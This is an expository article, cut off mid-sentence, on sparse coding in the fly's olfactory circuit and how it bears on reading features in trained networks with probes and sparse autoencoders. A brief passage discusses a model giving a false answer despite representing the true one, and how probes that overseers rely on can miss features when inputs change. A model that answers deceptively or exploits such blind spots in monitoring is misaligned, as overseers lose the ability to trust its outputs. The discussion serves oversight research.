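# Sparse expansion coding in the fly's olfactory circuit and what it predicts about reading features in trained networks

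## What are sparse expansion coding and feature readout?

Sparse expansion coding represents signals by feeding a small set of input channels into a much larger set of neurons, only a small fraction of which respond to any one input. Fruit flies use it for smell. About 50 channels, one for each type of smell receptor, feed about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. These cells are in the mushroom body, where the fly stores its memories of smells. The mammalian cerebellum has a similar layout. Kleyko and Rachkovskij (2025), in *On Design Choices in Similarity-Preserving Sparse Randomized Embeddings*, call the principle "Expand & Sparsify". A random projection maps the input into many more dimensions, and then only the most strongly excited neurons stay active.

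Feature readout is the problem of working out what an artificial neural network has represented about its input. A network such as a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, and researchers try to tell from those numbers what it has represented, for instance that a text is in French. People who oversee AI systems want such readings because a model can give a false answer either because it has not represented the true one or despite having represented it, and the answer alone may not show which happened. A reading could distinguish these cases and warn people before they act on the answer, provided that it rarely misses a problem and rarely raises false alarms.

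The fly is useful here because its brain contains a small, well-mapped version of the same problem. The circuit starts with a crowded code and ends with output neurons that do little more than add up their inputs. It is much less clear whether training gives artificial networks a code that is as easy to read.

### How combinations separate two similar smells

Suppose a fly has N = 50 input channels. Smell A activates ten of them, and smell B activates eight of those ten plus two others. Flies learn by changing the connections from whichever cells are active when a reward or punishment arrives. If those connections came directly from the input channels, 80% of the connections that changed for A would also carry the response to B, and a fly that had learned to avoid A would largely avoid B too.

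Suppose we add cells that each sample two channels and fire only when both are active. Smell A activates 45 pairs of channels, and 28 of those pairs lie within the shared eight, so the two smells share 62% of their pair-detecting cells. If each cell needs three active channels, the overlap falls to 56 of 120, or 47%. If each needs five, it falls to 56 of 252, or 22%.

The argument goes back to Marr (1969), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, which gives the general formula. If each of two inputs has L active channels and W of these are common to both, the share of common groups of size R is

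W(W−1)…(W−R+1) / L(L−1)…(L−R+1),

which approaches (W/L)^R when the numbers are large. For large inputs with 80% of their channels in common, groups of five bring the overlap down to 33%.

Fifty channels form about 2.1 million groups of five, so 2,000 cells can sample at most about 0.1% of them. If each cell needed all five of its channels to be active, smell A would activate only 0.25 cells on average, too few to encode the smell. Cells can avoid this problem by sampling more channels and responding when only some of them are active. The table shows the toy case for 2,000 cells with random wiring.

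| Channels sampled per cell | Active channels needed to fire | Cells that fire for A | Share of all cells | Share of A's cells that also fire for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 73 | 3.7% | 62% |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.6% | 47% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.01% | 22% |
| 7 | 3 | 265 | 13% | 62% |
| 7 | 4 | 46 | 2.3% | 45% |

Researchers have names for several of this table's columns and ratios. The synaptic degree, K, is the number of channels that one cell samples, about 7 for a real Kenyon cell. The coding level, f, is the fraction of cells that fire for a typical input, and a code with a low coding level is sparse. The expansion ratio, M/N, is the number of expansion cells divided by the number of channels, here 2,000/50 = 40. The coding level of real Kenyon cells falls between those in the last two rows. Parnas, Manoim and Lin (2024), in *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, estimate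 that roughly 5% to 10% of the cells respond reliably to a smell.

The threshold is essential. If sugar comes with smells that switch on exactly one of two channels, no weighted sum of the channels can sort the smells correctly at any cutoff, because weights that give a high total for each channel alone also give a high total for both together. Adding a third cell with a threshold that lets it fire only when both channels are active solves this. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 on the three inputs, the totals for "neither", "first only", "second only" and "both" are 0, 1, 1 and 0. A third cell that just added the two channels would not help, since a weighted sum of sums is still a weighted sum of the original channels. Parnas and colleagues illustrate the same effect with red and blue dots that no straight line can separate on a flat sheet, but that a plane may separate once a third dimension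 is added.

An animal needs to discriminate between inputs, but it also needs to generalise, which means giving the same response to inputs that differ in ways that don't matter. The same flower never produces quite the same neural response twice, and natural smells are mixtures that vary, so the overlap that remains in the table is partly useful. A code with a single cell for each smell would have no overlap, but as Parnas and colleagues point out, it could hold only 2,000 smells, and the fly would miss a smell whenever its one cell failed to fire. The trade-off also applies beyond insects. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares two model populations that respond to colour and shape. Neurons that mix colour and shape at random give high discrimination and poor generalisation, and neurons with a minimal, structured selectivity give the reverse.

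Researchers disagree about how much sparseness helps the fly tell very similar smells apart. In the toy case, raising the threshold from three channels to four cuts the overlap from 62% to 45%, but the toy case has no noise and gives every active channel the same strength. *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice* argues that in real circuits, the cells that stay active under stronger inhibition are the most reliable ones, and that these overlap more between similar smells. On this view, sparse coding is useful because it leaves room for many memories. If each smell uses 5% of the cells, and the fly can learn a new smell only when it shares no cell with an old one (a deliberately strict rule), the fly has room for 20 smells.

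### Features in a network layer

An artificial network computes in layers, and a layer of width d produces d numbers, called activations, for each input. For example, a layer of width 2 might produce (2.0, 0.5) for a French sentence and (0.3, 1.0) for an English one. A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as "this text is in French".

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that someone has fitted to detect one named feature, often with a threshold. With weights 1 and −0.5, the probe gives 1.75 for the French sentence and −0.2 for the English one, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies both correctly. An output neuron in the mushroom body works in much the same way, except that the fly's learning sets the weights.

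Most of the theory assumes that features add up. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, a list of d numbers, and the layer's activations h are the sum of the directions of the active features, each scaled by its strength xᵢ:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_F w_F,

where F is the number of features. Usually only a few of them, k, are active at once. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, checked this on an image network with a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The activations for the first two pictures, added together, came close to the activations for the third. Ten further examples supported the result, and adding up raw pixels did not work. That is a small test, and there are known exceptions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, cite language models in which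 some quantities follow curves and some concepts take up several dimensions. The sum is best taken as a good first approximation.

If there are no more features than dimensions, every feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others, and a probe can read each one cleanly. Superposition is what happens when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so that some directions must overlap. A probe with weights vᵢ then reports

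vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)xᵢ + the sum of (vᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ over all other features j.

Everything after the plus sign is interference, the part of the reading caused by other features in the layer that are active on the same input. The fly has a related problem, but it can confuse two smells even when it meets them on different days, because they share cells in memory.

A small example has three features in two dimensions. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Each feature has a probe that uses the feature's direction as its weights. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three probes output 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative values are entirely interference, and replacing negative values with zero (an operation called ReLU) removes them. The result is then exactly right, even though the space has room for only two features at right angles.

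With the first two features both at full strength, the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The reader still identifies which features are active, which is called support recovery, but it halves their strengths. When all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for an input with no features. Shi and colleagues note that no reader can separate those two cases. Superposition therefore relies on features being sparse enough for bad combinations to be rare. The overlaps are also much smaller in wide layers. For three features in a plane, the largest overlap can't be smaller than 0.5, while for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions the same bound falls to 0.03.

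A neuron that responds to several features is not proof of superposition, although people often treat it as such. In a two-neuron layer, for example, features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) each involve both neurons, but their directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other.

All of this requires knowing the directions, which nobody is given in a trained network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to look for them by rewriting activations as a sparse combination of many learned directions. Each unit in its expanded layer, called a latent, stands for one direction. In the fan example, an ideal sparse autoencoder has three latents. It turns the activations (1, 0) into the latents (1, 0, 0) and multiplies these by their directions to get (1, 0) back. It is less accurate when the first two features occur together. If it uses the simple probes above,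 its latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and its reconstruction is half as long as it should be. It also has to learn the directions from activations alone, without labels for what the latents mean.

The fly spreads a few channels across many cells, and *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm* (2026) describes its code as one that "expands rather than compresses the dimension". A superposed layer instead puts many features into few dimensions. M/N compares the sizes of two sets of neurons, while F/d compares the number of input properties with the number of neurons. A layer can be wider than the one before it and still hold more features than it has dimensions, so expansion alone doesn't rule out superposition. A sparse autoencoder is closer to the fly's arrangement because it spreads a superposed layer over many units, few of which are active, but it does this after training, to help an outside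 observer read the features.

### Three meanings of "readable"

In the weakest sense, a feature is readable if some reader, however complex, can predict it better with the activations than without them. A feature that is readable in this sense may still not be usable by anything downstream. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that information in the brain must also be explicit for later structures to access it, and they use the retina as an example. Everything an animal sees passes through its retina, but no simple sum of retinal cell activity indicates that a face is in view.

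A more demanding sense is that a linear reader can extract the feature. The sugar example does not meet this standard, because no linear probe can compute whether exactly one of the two channels is active, even though the channels fully determine the answer. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a linear reader recovers the features only partly. They store two independent on-or-off features in a single dimension as h = x₁ − x₂. A linear reader cannot explain more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A reader with a ReLU explains 99% when each feature is active on 1% of inputs, because it errs only when both are active.

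A probe that is poor at reporting a feature's strength can still be good at detecting whether the feature is present. In the fan example, a weighted sum can explain at most two thirds of each feature's variance if the features are independent and equally common. But if the features are simply on or off, a probe with a threshold of 0.25 correctly identifies whether the first one is on in seven of the eight possible combinations, and fails only when all three are on.

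Oversight depends on the strictest sense, in which the reader must extract the feature reliably on new inputs, including inputs unlike those used to fit the reader. A probe for the second feature in the fan might be fitted on inputs where only one feature is ever active, and make no mistakes on them. If a new input has the first feature at strength 1 and the second at 0.5, the interference is −0.5 and the reading is exactly zero. The probe then misses the second feature, which it would have caught had that feature been active alone. Such misses are rare if features are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs, because another feature is then active alongside a given active feature only about 2% of the time. But if the new inputs come from a setting where the two features usually occur together at these strengths, the probe misses the second feature most of the time, even though the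 network and the probe are unchanged.

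## How does the fly turn a smell into a sparse code?

A smell signal passes through four kinds of neuron before it affects what a fly does. Receptor neurons detect the molecules, projection neurons carry the signals into the brain, Kenyon cells recode them, and output neurons add up the Kenyon cells' activity. The code is still dense in the projection neurons and becomes sparse only in the Kenyon cells.

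### From the antennae to the mushroom body

Most receptor neurons carry a single type of receptor, and most types respond to many different molecules. Neurons with the same receptor connect to the same small knot of tissue, called a glomerulus, so each glomerulus collects the signal from one type of receptor. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*, a map of the connections in this part of the fly's brain, counts 51 glomeruli for smell.

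Each projection neuron that matters for learning takes its main input from one glomerulus. In *Olfactory Representations by Drosophila Mushroom Body Neurons*, Turner, Bazhenov and Laurent (2007) estimate that about 40 receptor neurons converge on the projection neurons of one channel. Averaging their signals removes much of the noise, reducing its standard deviation by a factor of about six if the noise is independent across neurons.

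Local neurons link the glomeruli and even out differences in strength between smells. *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination* (Lin, Bygrave and colleagues, 2014) gives an example. Isoamyl acetate makes 24 types of receptor neuron fire at a combined 2,030 spikes per second, while δ-decalactone, a much weaker smell, makes them fire at 286. In a standard model of the next step, the totals for the projection neurons are 1,238 and 937, so the ratio between the two smells falls from about 7 to 1.3. This step does not necessarily make smells more distinct. In the same model, the correlation between the patterns for isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate rises slightly, from 0.47 to 0.55.

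In the wiring map, 126 projection neurons continue to the mushroom body. Each one ends in 1 to 20 swellings, and about ten Kenyon cells wrap claw-shaped branches around each swelling. A single projection neuron therefore reaches 10 to 200 of the 2,000 Kenyon cells (Elkahlah, Rogow and colleagues, 2020, *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body*). The combinations of projection neurons and Kenyon cells look largely random and differ between flies and even between the two sides of one brain.

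Estimates of the number of inputs per Kenyon cell, K, vary. Elkahlah and colleagues report 3 to 10 claws, with an average of five. Turner and colleagues estimated about seven inputs indirectly. With no smell present, they counted about 33 small voltage jumps per second in a Kenyon cell, while a projection neuron fired about 4.6 times per second. If every spike causes one jump, the cell has 33/4.6 ≈ 7 inputs. Their separate anatomical estimate was 13. Seven is a reasonable working value for K, and theoretical work puts small numbers like this near the optimum for telling smells apart.

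### How much sparser the code becomes

Turner and colleagues recorded the voltage of individual Kenyon cells in living flies. They tested 71 cells with about ten smells each, from a set of 25, and compared them with 37 projection neurons recorded under the same conditions. A Kenyon cell counted as responding to a smell if it fired well above its usual rate on at least half of the presentations of that smell. By this measure, an average smell activated 59% of the projection neurons and 6% of the Kenyon cells. The average projection neuron responded to 53% of the smells it was tested with, and the average Kenyon cell to 6%.

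A Kenyon cell can receive a signal without firing. Every cell tested showed a voltage change for at least one smell, but the change was rarely large enough to make the cell fire. Cells that did fire produced only a few spikes per smell, about two in one of the three main cell types and five in another. In the third type, called γ cells, only one of the 15 cells tested fired for any smell.

The team also checked whether smells were further apart in the Kenyon cells than in the receptor neurons. They wrote each smell as a list of firing rates, one per neuron, and measured the separation between two smells as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their lists. This is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns that share no active cells. Of the 28 pairs among eight smells, 24 were further apart in a sample of 40 Kenyon cells than in published recordings from 24 types of receptor neuron. All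 four exceptions involved methyl salicylate, which strongly excites only one of those receptor types, so its code is already sparse in the receptor neurons and there is little separation left to gain.

This is good evidence that average responses become more distinct, but it provides little information about noise, because the team averaged each response over several presentations before comparing them. The sample was also small. If about 6% of cells responded, as in the main experiment, each smell activated only two or three of the 40 cells.

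Most Kenyon cells seem to respond to combinations of channels. A cell could also be selective because it responds only to the strong signals of one channel, so Turner and colleagues tested this explanation on the 22 cells that responded to at least two smells. For each cell, they looked for a receptor type whose responses would match the cell's once a threshold removed the weak ones. They found a match for only four cells. Some of the others could match receptor types without published recordings, but the team calculated a less than 1% probability that so many would be unmatched by chance.

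### How the threshold and shared inhibition keep cells quiet

A Kenyon cell fires when its voltage rises about 21.5 millivolts above its resting level. One spike from a projection neuron raises it by only about 1.4 millivolts, and most of that effect is gone within about 12 milliseconds. About 15 spikes must therefore arrive almost together. A typical cell is connected to fewer projection neurons than that, so several of them must fire rapidly at the same time. If the effects simply add up, ten inputs would each need to fire about 130 times per second to hold the cell at its threshold, compared with 4.6 times per second at rest.

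Turner and colleagues built these numbers into a model of 1,000 Kenyon cells and fed it the recorded responses of 23 projection neurons to one smell, benzaldehyde. With about ten inputs per cell, roughly 6% of the model cells fired, as in the real fly, even though the model had no inhibition. But when the team reduced the effect of each spike only slightly, from 1.4 to 1.2 millivolts, the model needed 15 inputs per cell to reach the same 6%.

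A fixed threshold works less well when smells differ in how many channels they activate. The table shows a toy circuit in which each Kenyon cell samples seven of 50 channels at random, and all active channels are equally strong. A smell that activates 30 channels activates 60% of them, close to the 59% that Turner and colleagues measured.

| Channels the smell activates | Cells that fire if they need 5 active inputs | Cells that fire if they need 6 | Cells that fire if they need all 7 |
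|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 | 8% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 30 of 50 | 41% | 14% | 2% |
| 40 of 50 | 87% | 57% | 19% |

If cells always need six active inputs to fire, the narrowest smell in the table activates almost none of them and the broadest activates more than half. Lin and colleagues found the same problem in more detailed models, where sparse coding is confined to a "narrow, unstable band between silence and indiscriminate firing". In the toy circuit, raising the requirement from five inputs to six and then seven as the smell gets broader keeps the share of active cells between 8% and 19%.

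Inhibition cancels part of a cell's excitation, so the cell needs more input to fire. In the fly, most of this inhibition comes from a single large neuron on each side of the brain, the anterior paired lateral neuron (APL). Kenyon cells excite APL, which inhibits them in turn, so the more strongly a smell drives the Kenyon cells as a group, the more inhibition they all receive.

Lin and colleagues worked out this loop one connection at a time, using genes that silence or activate chosen neurons when the fly is warmed. When they blocked the output of all Kenyon cells, the cells' responses to smells grew much larger, which showed that this output normally suppresses them. Responses in the projection neurons did not grow, so the inhibition must act within the mushroom body. Blocking one type of Kenyon cell at a time had little or no effect, presumably because the other types kept APL active.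 Activating APL almost abolished the Kenyon cells' responses, and blocking it greatly increased them.

*Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that APL inhibits Kenyon cells near its active region more strongly than distant ones, because activity in one part of this large neuron fades before it reaches the rest. Parnas and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical Kenyon cell inhibits itself about 40% more strongly than it inhibits any other single cell. Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021), in *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity*, found that APL also evens out responses in the part of the mushroom body where Kenyon cells receive their inputs. Kenyon cells also inhibit one another directly, which may be why blocking APL alone raises their activity less than blocking the output of all Kenyon cells.

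Locusts reach a similar coding level with a different mechanism. Turner and colleagues compare the fly with earlier recordings in which a smell activated 64% of a locust's projection neurons and 11% of its Kenyon cells. A locust Kenyon cell has about 400 inputs and needs about 70 active at once to fire. Pulses of inhibition reset it about 20 times per second, so weaker inputs don't have time to build up. Turner and colleagues found no such rhythm in the fly's Kenyon cells. Two distantly related insects reach a sparse code in different ways, which suggests that sparseness itself is useful, though two species are a small sample.

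### How output neurons use the code

The 2,000 Kenyon cells converge on only 34 output neurons (Hige, Aso and colleagues, 2015, *Plasticity-driven individualization of olfactory coding in mushroom body output neurons*). Some output neurons promote approach and others promote avoidance. When a shock accompanies a smell, dopamine neurons release dopamine around the Kenyon cells' connections to neurons that promote approach. This weakens the connections from Kenyon cells active at that moment, so the smell now drives approach less strongly and the fly tends to avoid it. In the same way, rewards weaken the connections to neurons that promote avoidance.

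Parnas and colleagues note that the dopamine probably reaches every Kenyon cell in the affected region, so a memory stays specific to one smell only because learning is limited to the active cells.

Suppose smell A activates 100 Kenyon cells, each of which adds 1 unit of input to an approach neuron and 1 unit to an avoidance neuron. A shock delivered with smell A then halves the strength of those cells' connections to the approach neuron. Smell A now gives the approach neuron 50 units and the avoidance neuron 100. Smell B also activates 100 cells. If it shares 60 of them with A, its approach total falls to 70, even though the fly never received a shock with B. If it shares only 20, the total falls to 90.

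### What happens when researchers block APL

If overlap spreads learned avoidance in this way, a fly without working APL neurons should confuse similar smells. Lin and colleagues first imaged the Kenyon cells' responses to seven smells and found that blocking APL made each response less sparse and the responses to different smells more strongly correlated. They got the same result with a toxin that blocks APL's output by a different mechanism.

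They then trained and tested 694 flies one at a time. Their genetic method randomly silenced the APL neuron on neither side, one side or both sides of the brain, and they dissected each fly afterwards to find out which. This let them compare flies of the same genetic stock without knowing during the test which ones had working APL neurons. The silencing took effect at 32 °C but not at 21 °C, so they could also compare results at the two temperatures.

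Each fly was in a small chamber with a different smell flowing in from each end. For one minute, it received electric shocks along with one smell. Five minutes later, the researchers gave it a choice between the two smells and measured how much more time it spent on the side without the punished smell than before training. The punished smell was always a 4:1 mixture of isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate. The alternative was a 1:4 mixture of the same chemicals in the difficult task and δ-decalactone in the easy task.

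At 32 °C, flies with both APL neurons silenced did worse on the difficult task than flies with neither silenced. They did not do worse at 21 °C (P = 0.0012 for this dependence on temperature). On the easy task, silencing APL made no detectable difference at either temperature. Each group had between 16 and 55 flies.

Imaging with the same smells suggests an explanation. Blocking APL made the responses to both mixtures less sparse and more alike, but it didn't increase the overlap between the 4:1 mixture and δ-decalactone. The punished smell was the same in both tasks, so its code became less sparse by the same amount in both, but learning suffered only when its overlap with the other smell increased. This is strong evidence that overlap matters more for discrimination than the number of active cells.

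In the easy task, flies might distinguish the smells by strength, because δ-decalactone excites receptor neurons much less than the mixtures do. But silencing APL also had no significant effect on discrimination between a second pair of dissimilar smells, 3-octanol and 4-methylcyclohexanol. A harder problem is that APL might affect discrimination in some way unrelated to sparseness. Lin and colleagues accept this possibility and say that a conclusive test would have to directly activate chosen sets of Kenyon cells with different amounts of overlap, which was not technically possible at the time.

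A smaller loss of inhibition seems harmless or even helpful. When the team reduced APL's production of its inhibitory transmitter instead of blocking its output, Kenyon cell activity rose only modestly and the code stayed about as sparse. In preliminary tests with a similar method, flies could still learn the difficult task. Earlier studies found that this kind of change improved learning of dissimilar smells. Lin and colleagues suggest that slightly stronger Kenyon cell responses make a memory easier to retrieve, and that harm begins when the responses become broad enough to overlap.

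### What happens when the wiring changes

Researchers can also alter the code by changing the number of Kenyon cells, M, or the number of inputs to each cell, K. In the toy circuit from the introduction, smells A and B each activate ten of 50 channels, with eight in common. If a cell needs at least three active inputs to fire, raising K from 7 to 10 increases the share of cells that fire for A from 13% to 31%, and the share of those cells that also fire for B from 62% to 71%. Changing M doesn't affect either percentage, apart from chance variation.

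Elkahlah and colleagues found that these two numbers can be changed separately in a living fly, because losing some Kenyon cells does not make the rest grow more claws. Four precursor cells on each side of the brain each produce about 500 Kenyon cells, and the team killed some of these precursors by feeding a drug to newly hatched larvae. The surviving Kenyon cells grew the usual number of claws, while the projection neurons formed fewer swellings. One type formed about five instead of the usual ten or so. In flies with extra Kenyon cells, sometimes more than double the usual number, the projection neurons formed up to twice as many swellings. The Kenyon cells therefore determine K, and the projection neurons adjust their number of swellings to fit.

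Odour responses stayed sparse in brains with fewer Kenyon cells, as the toy circuit predicts. Later experiments changed both M and K and confirmed that the cells' selectivity depends on how many inputs each cell has, not on how many cells there are. As Parnas and colleagues summarise this work, the more inputs a cell had, the more likely it was to respond to a given smell. Flies whose Kenyon cells had extra inputs showed more overlap between smells and were worse at telling them apart. Flies with fewer Kenyon cells could still make simple discriminations, and flies with extra cells did better than normal.

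These results show that M and K have different effects. Extra cells can help the fly even though they don't make each cell more selective, presumably because the output neurons have more combinations to draw on. Extra inputs without a higher threshold make each cell less selective, and flies become worse at telling odours apart. This supports the conclusion from the APL work, where increasing overlap by a different route also made discrimination worse.

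### Why differences between Kenyon cells matter

The toy circuit treats all Kenyon cells as alike, but real ones differ in the number and strength of their inputs and in their firing thresholds. The number of inputs alone can greatly change how often a cell fires. If every cell fires when at least three inputs are active, and a smell activates ten of 50 channels, a cell with three inputs has a 0.6% chance of firing, while a cell with ten inputs has a 31% chance. A cell that never fires or fires for every smell is useless for telling smells apart.

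Abdelrahman, Vasilaki and Lin (2021), in *Compensatory variability in network parameters enhances memory performance*, used a model of the mushroom body to measure how much variation among Kenyon cells reduces accuracy. The model had 2,000 Kenyon cells, APL inhibition, and two output neurons, one for approach and one for avoidance. It learned which of 100 smells came with reward and which with punishment, and the researchers then tested it on noisy versions of the same smells. When all cells had the same number of inputs, input strength and threshold, the model chose correctly 72.5% of the time. When all three varied as much as they do in real flies, accuracy fell to 64%. Guessing would give 50%, so the variation removed more than a third of the model's advantage over chance.

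The uniform model also did better than the varied one across different numbers of smells, noise levels, learning speeds and levels of randomness in the model's choices. With measured receptor responses to 110 real smells, instead of artificial responses based on them, the model scored 78.1% with uniform cells and 63.9% with varied ones.

In the model with varied cells, the average responses to different smells were closer together, and the activity varied along fewer independent directions (it had a lower dimension). This left the output neurons less room to separate rewarded smells from punished ones. Noise was not the main cause of the loss, since responses to repeated presentations of the same smell clustered about equally well in both models. So a code with an average coding level of 10% can be good or poor, depending on how evenly the cells share the firing.

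Accuracy recovered when the differences between cells compensated for one another, so that all cells had about the same average activity. For example, a cell with a high threshold could have stronger inputs, or a cell with many inputs could have weaker ones. Each property still varied as much among the cells in this version as it does among real ones. Abdelrahman and colleagues found that compensation worked both when cells adjusted to their own activity and when the properties were correlated from the start.

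The same team then looked for signs of compensation in a wiring map of a real fly. Kenyon cells with more inputs tended to have fewer contact points per input, suggesting that each input was weaker. Cells with more total excitation also tended to receive more inhibition. The model predicts both correlations, but a wiring map can't show how strong each connection actually is or whether the pattern improves the fly's memory.

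Experiments in living flies show that compensation happens but has limits. In one that Parnas and colleagues describe, researchers kept APL artificially active for four days, and the mushroom body adapted by reducing the inhibition and increasing the Kenyon cells' excitation. But Kenyon cells do not make up for a complete loss of inhibition, and they stayed too active when researchers gave them extra inputs. One possible reason is that cells normally compensate by adjusting their number of inputs, which they can't do if an experiment controls that number. Another is that they weaken their inputs or raise their thresholds too little.

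## How much does random expansion help a simple reader, and what does it cost?

Extra Kenyon cells help only if they respond differently from one another. If two thousand cells all copied the same channel, an output neuron would receive the same signal from each. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, worked out how much variety random wiring creates and how much it helps a reader that only adds up its inputs.

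### How random wiring adds dimensions

A basic requirement is that cells sample different sets of channels. If each of M cells picks K of N channels at random, there are C(N,K) possible sets and M(M−1)/2 pairs of cells that might match. The chance that no two cells match is therefore about

exp(−M(M−1) / (2·C(N,K))).

For the fly, with N = 50 and M = 2,000, the chance that every Kenyon cell has its own combination of inputs is 0.39 with five inputs per cell, 0.88 with six and 0.98 with seven.

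Different wiring doesn't guarantee different responses, though. Two cells that share six of their seven channels will usually fire together. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues therefore used a measure called dimension, which is the effective number of independent directions in which the cells' activity varies. It comes from the eigenvalues λᵢ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the independent directions:

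dim = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If activity varies equally in three directions, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1, and the dimension is 9/3 = 3. If one direction dominates, with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the dimension is 36/18 = 2.

Cells that only add up channels can't raise the dimension above N. However many cells there are, their activity has at most N eigenvalues above zero, and the formula never gives a dimension higher than that number. Suppose two channels are each on half the time, independently, so that their dimension is 2. Adding a third cell that sums them lowers the dimension to 1.6, because it adds variance in a direction that the channels already cover. If the third cell instead has a threshold, as in the sugar example, and fires only when both channels are on, the dimension rises from 2 to 2.1.

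If all cells vary equally, the formula becomes

dim = M / (1 + (M − 1)r²),

where r² is the average squared correlation between two different cells. This shows why adding cells eventually stops helping. The correlation depends on how the cells sample the channels and where their thresholds are, but not on how many cells there are, so the dimension can never exceed 1/r².

The table gives the dimension for a toy circuit of 2,000 cells and 50 channels. The channels' strengths vary independently, each following a bell curve. A cell fires when the sum of its inputs is in the top 10% of that cell's own values, so the coding level is f = 0.1. In the last column, inhibition subtracts from each cell the drive that all cells share.

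| Inputs per cell (K) | Dimension without inhibition | Dimension with inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 3 | 194 | 228 |
| 5 | 180 | 274 |
| 7 | 143 | 295 |
| 10 | 95 | 312 |
| 25 | 15 | 332 |

Without inhibition, the dimension peaks at three or four inputs per cell. Beyond that, cells share so many channels that they increasingly fire together. Inhibition removes this shared drive, so the dimension keeps rising slowly as each cell gets more inputs. Seven inputs per cell give 89% of the dimension that 25 give, with 14,000 connections instead of 50,000.

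The fly's inhibition is less exact than the toy model's, so its best K should fall between these extremes. In the more detailed models of Litwin-Kumar and colleagues, the dimension peaked at values of K that match the anatomy, about seven for Kenyon cells and about four for granule cells, which form the expanded layer of the mammalian cerebellum.

They also found that, at a coding level of 0.1, the benefit of adding cells levels off at expansion ratios of roughly 10 to 50. The toy circuit behaves similarly. With seven inputs per cell and inhibition, its dimension is 205 with 500 cells, 295 with 2,000 and 324 with 5,000, and it would be 346 with infinitely many. The fly's ratio of 40 is near the point where adding cells stops helping much.

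Other work on the cerebellum also supports a small K. In *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*, Billings, Piasini and colleagues (2014) modelled how a layer can make its code sparse without losing information about the input. The layer did this over the widest range of input activity when its cells had few inputs and a threshold that followed the network's overall activity. Most earlier theory tested models on random categories, which might have biased the results. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* used other kinds of task and found that the best K stays small even though the best coding level changes with the task.

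Evidence is mixed on whether K adjusts to the number of cells in each fly. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* compares wiring maps of two fly brains, one of which has more Kenyon cells of a common type. In that brain, each of these cells samples fewer channels, and a model based on the observed cell counts and wiring also puts the best K lower. But when Elkahlah and colleagues deliberately changed cell numbers, Kenyon cells kept their usual number of claws. Given that result, and because the wiring maps cover only two brains, the evidence better supports a general match between K and the theoretical optimum than an adjustment made in each fly.

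### How dimension determines the reader's errors

A higher dimension helps a reader because the smells it has learned interfere less with one another. Suppose a reader must learn that some smells are good (y = +1) and others bad (y = −1). Write each smell's response in the Kenyon cells as a list z of differences from the cells' average activity. A very simple learning rule adds up the P learned patterns, each multiplied by its label:

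w = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + y_P z_P.

When smell 1 comes back, noise has changed its pattern to z₁′. The reader's total is then

w·z₁′ = y₁(z₁·z₁′) + the sum of yⱼ(zⱼ·z₁′) over the other learned smells j.

The part that depends on y₁ is the signal. Its average size is (1 − D)Σλᵢ, where D measures noise in the expanded layer. D is 0 if the same smell always produces the same pattern and 1 if two responses to it are no more alike than responses to unrelated smells. The remaining terms are equally likely to push the total up or down, and their combined variance is about PΣλᵢ². Dividing the squared signal by this variance gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

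SNR = dim(1 − D)² / P.

The reader makes an error when the other smells change the sign of the total. If their combined effect follows a normal distribution, the error rate is the probability that the total falls more than √SNR standard deviations below its mean, which is ½ erfc(√(SNR/2)).

Without noise, a reader that has learned 20 smells and reads the 50 channels directly has an SNR of 50/20 = 2.5 and is wrong 5.7% of the time. With a dimension of 295, the SNR rises to 14.8 and errors almost disappear. The next table gives results for the toy circuit with seven inputs per cell when the channels have noise, measured on the same scale from 0 to 1.

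| What the reader uses | Error without noise | Error with channel noise of 0.2 | Error with channel noise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 channels directly | 5.7% | 10% | 21% |
| 2,000 cells, no inhibition | 0.4% | 8.4% | 25% |
| 2,000 cells with inhibition | 0.006% | 2.4% | 17% |
| Infinitely many cells with inhibition | 0.002% | 1.6% | 15% |

Most of the advantage disappears as noise grows. At a noise level of 0.5, the expansion without inhibition performs worse than no expansion, even though its dimension is almost three times higher.

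These figures apply to one simple learning rule and to unrelated smells. A reader that corrected its mistakes during training would usually do better. The formula is useful because it separates the effect of the dimension from the effect of D. A change to the circuit can raise the dimension and still hurt the reader if it raises D enough.

### Why random expansion amplifies noise

The noise in the table gets worse because the expansion itself increases it. In *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014) analysed clustered inputs, where each cluster contains noisy versions of one stimulus. They found that random expansion amplifies the variation within clusters, and that sparser codes amplify it more. In a lecture on this work, Sompolinsky gave an example in which one random layer increases the input noise from 0.2 to 0.6.

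The toy circuit gives similar figures. Starting from channel noise of 0.2, the noise in the expanded layer depends on the coding level:

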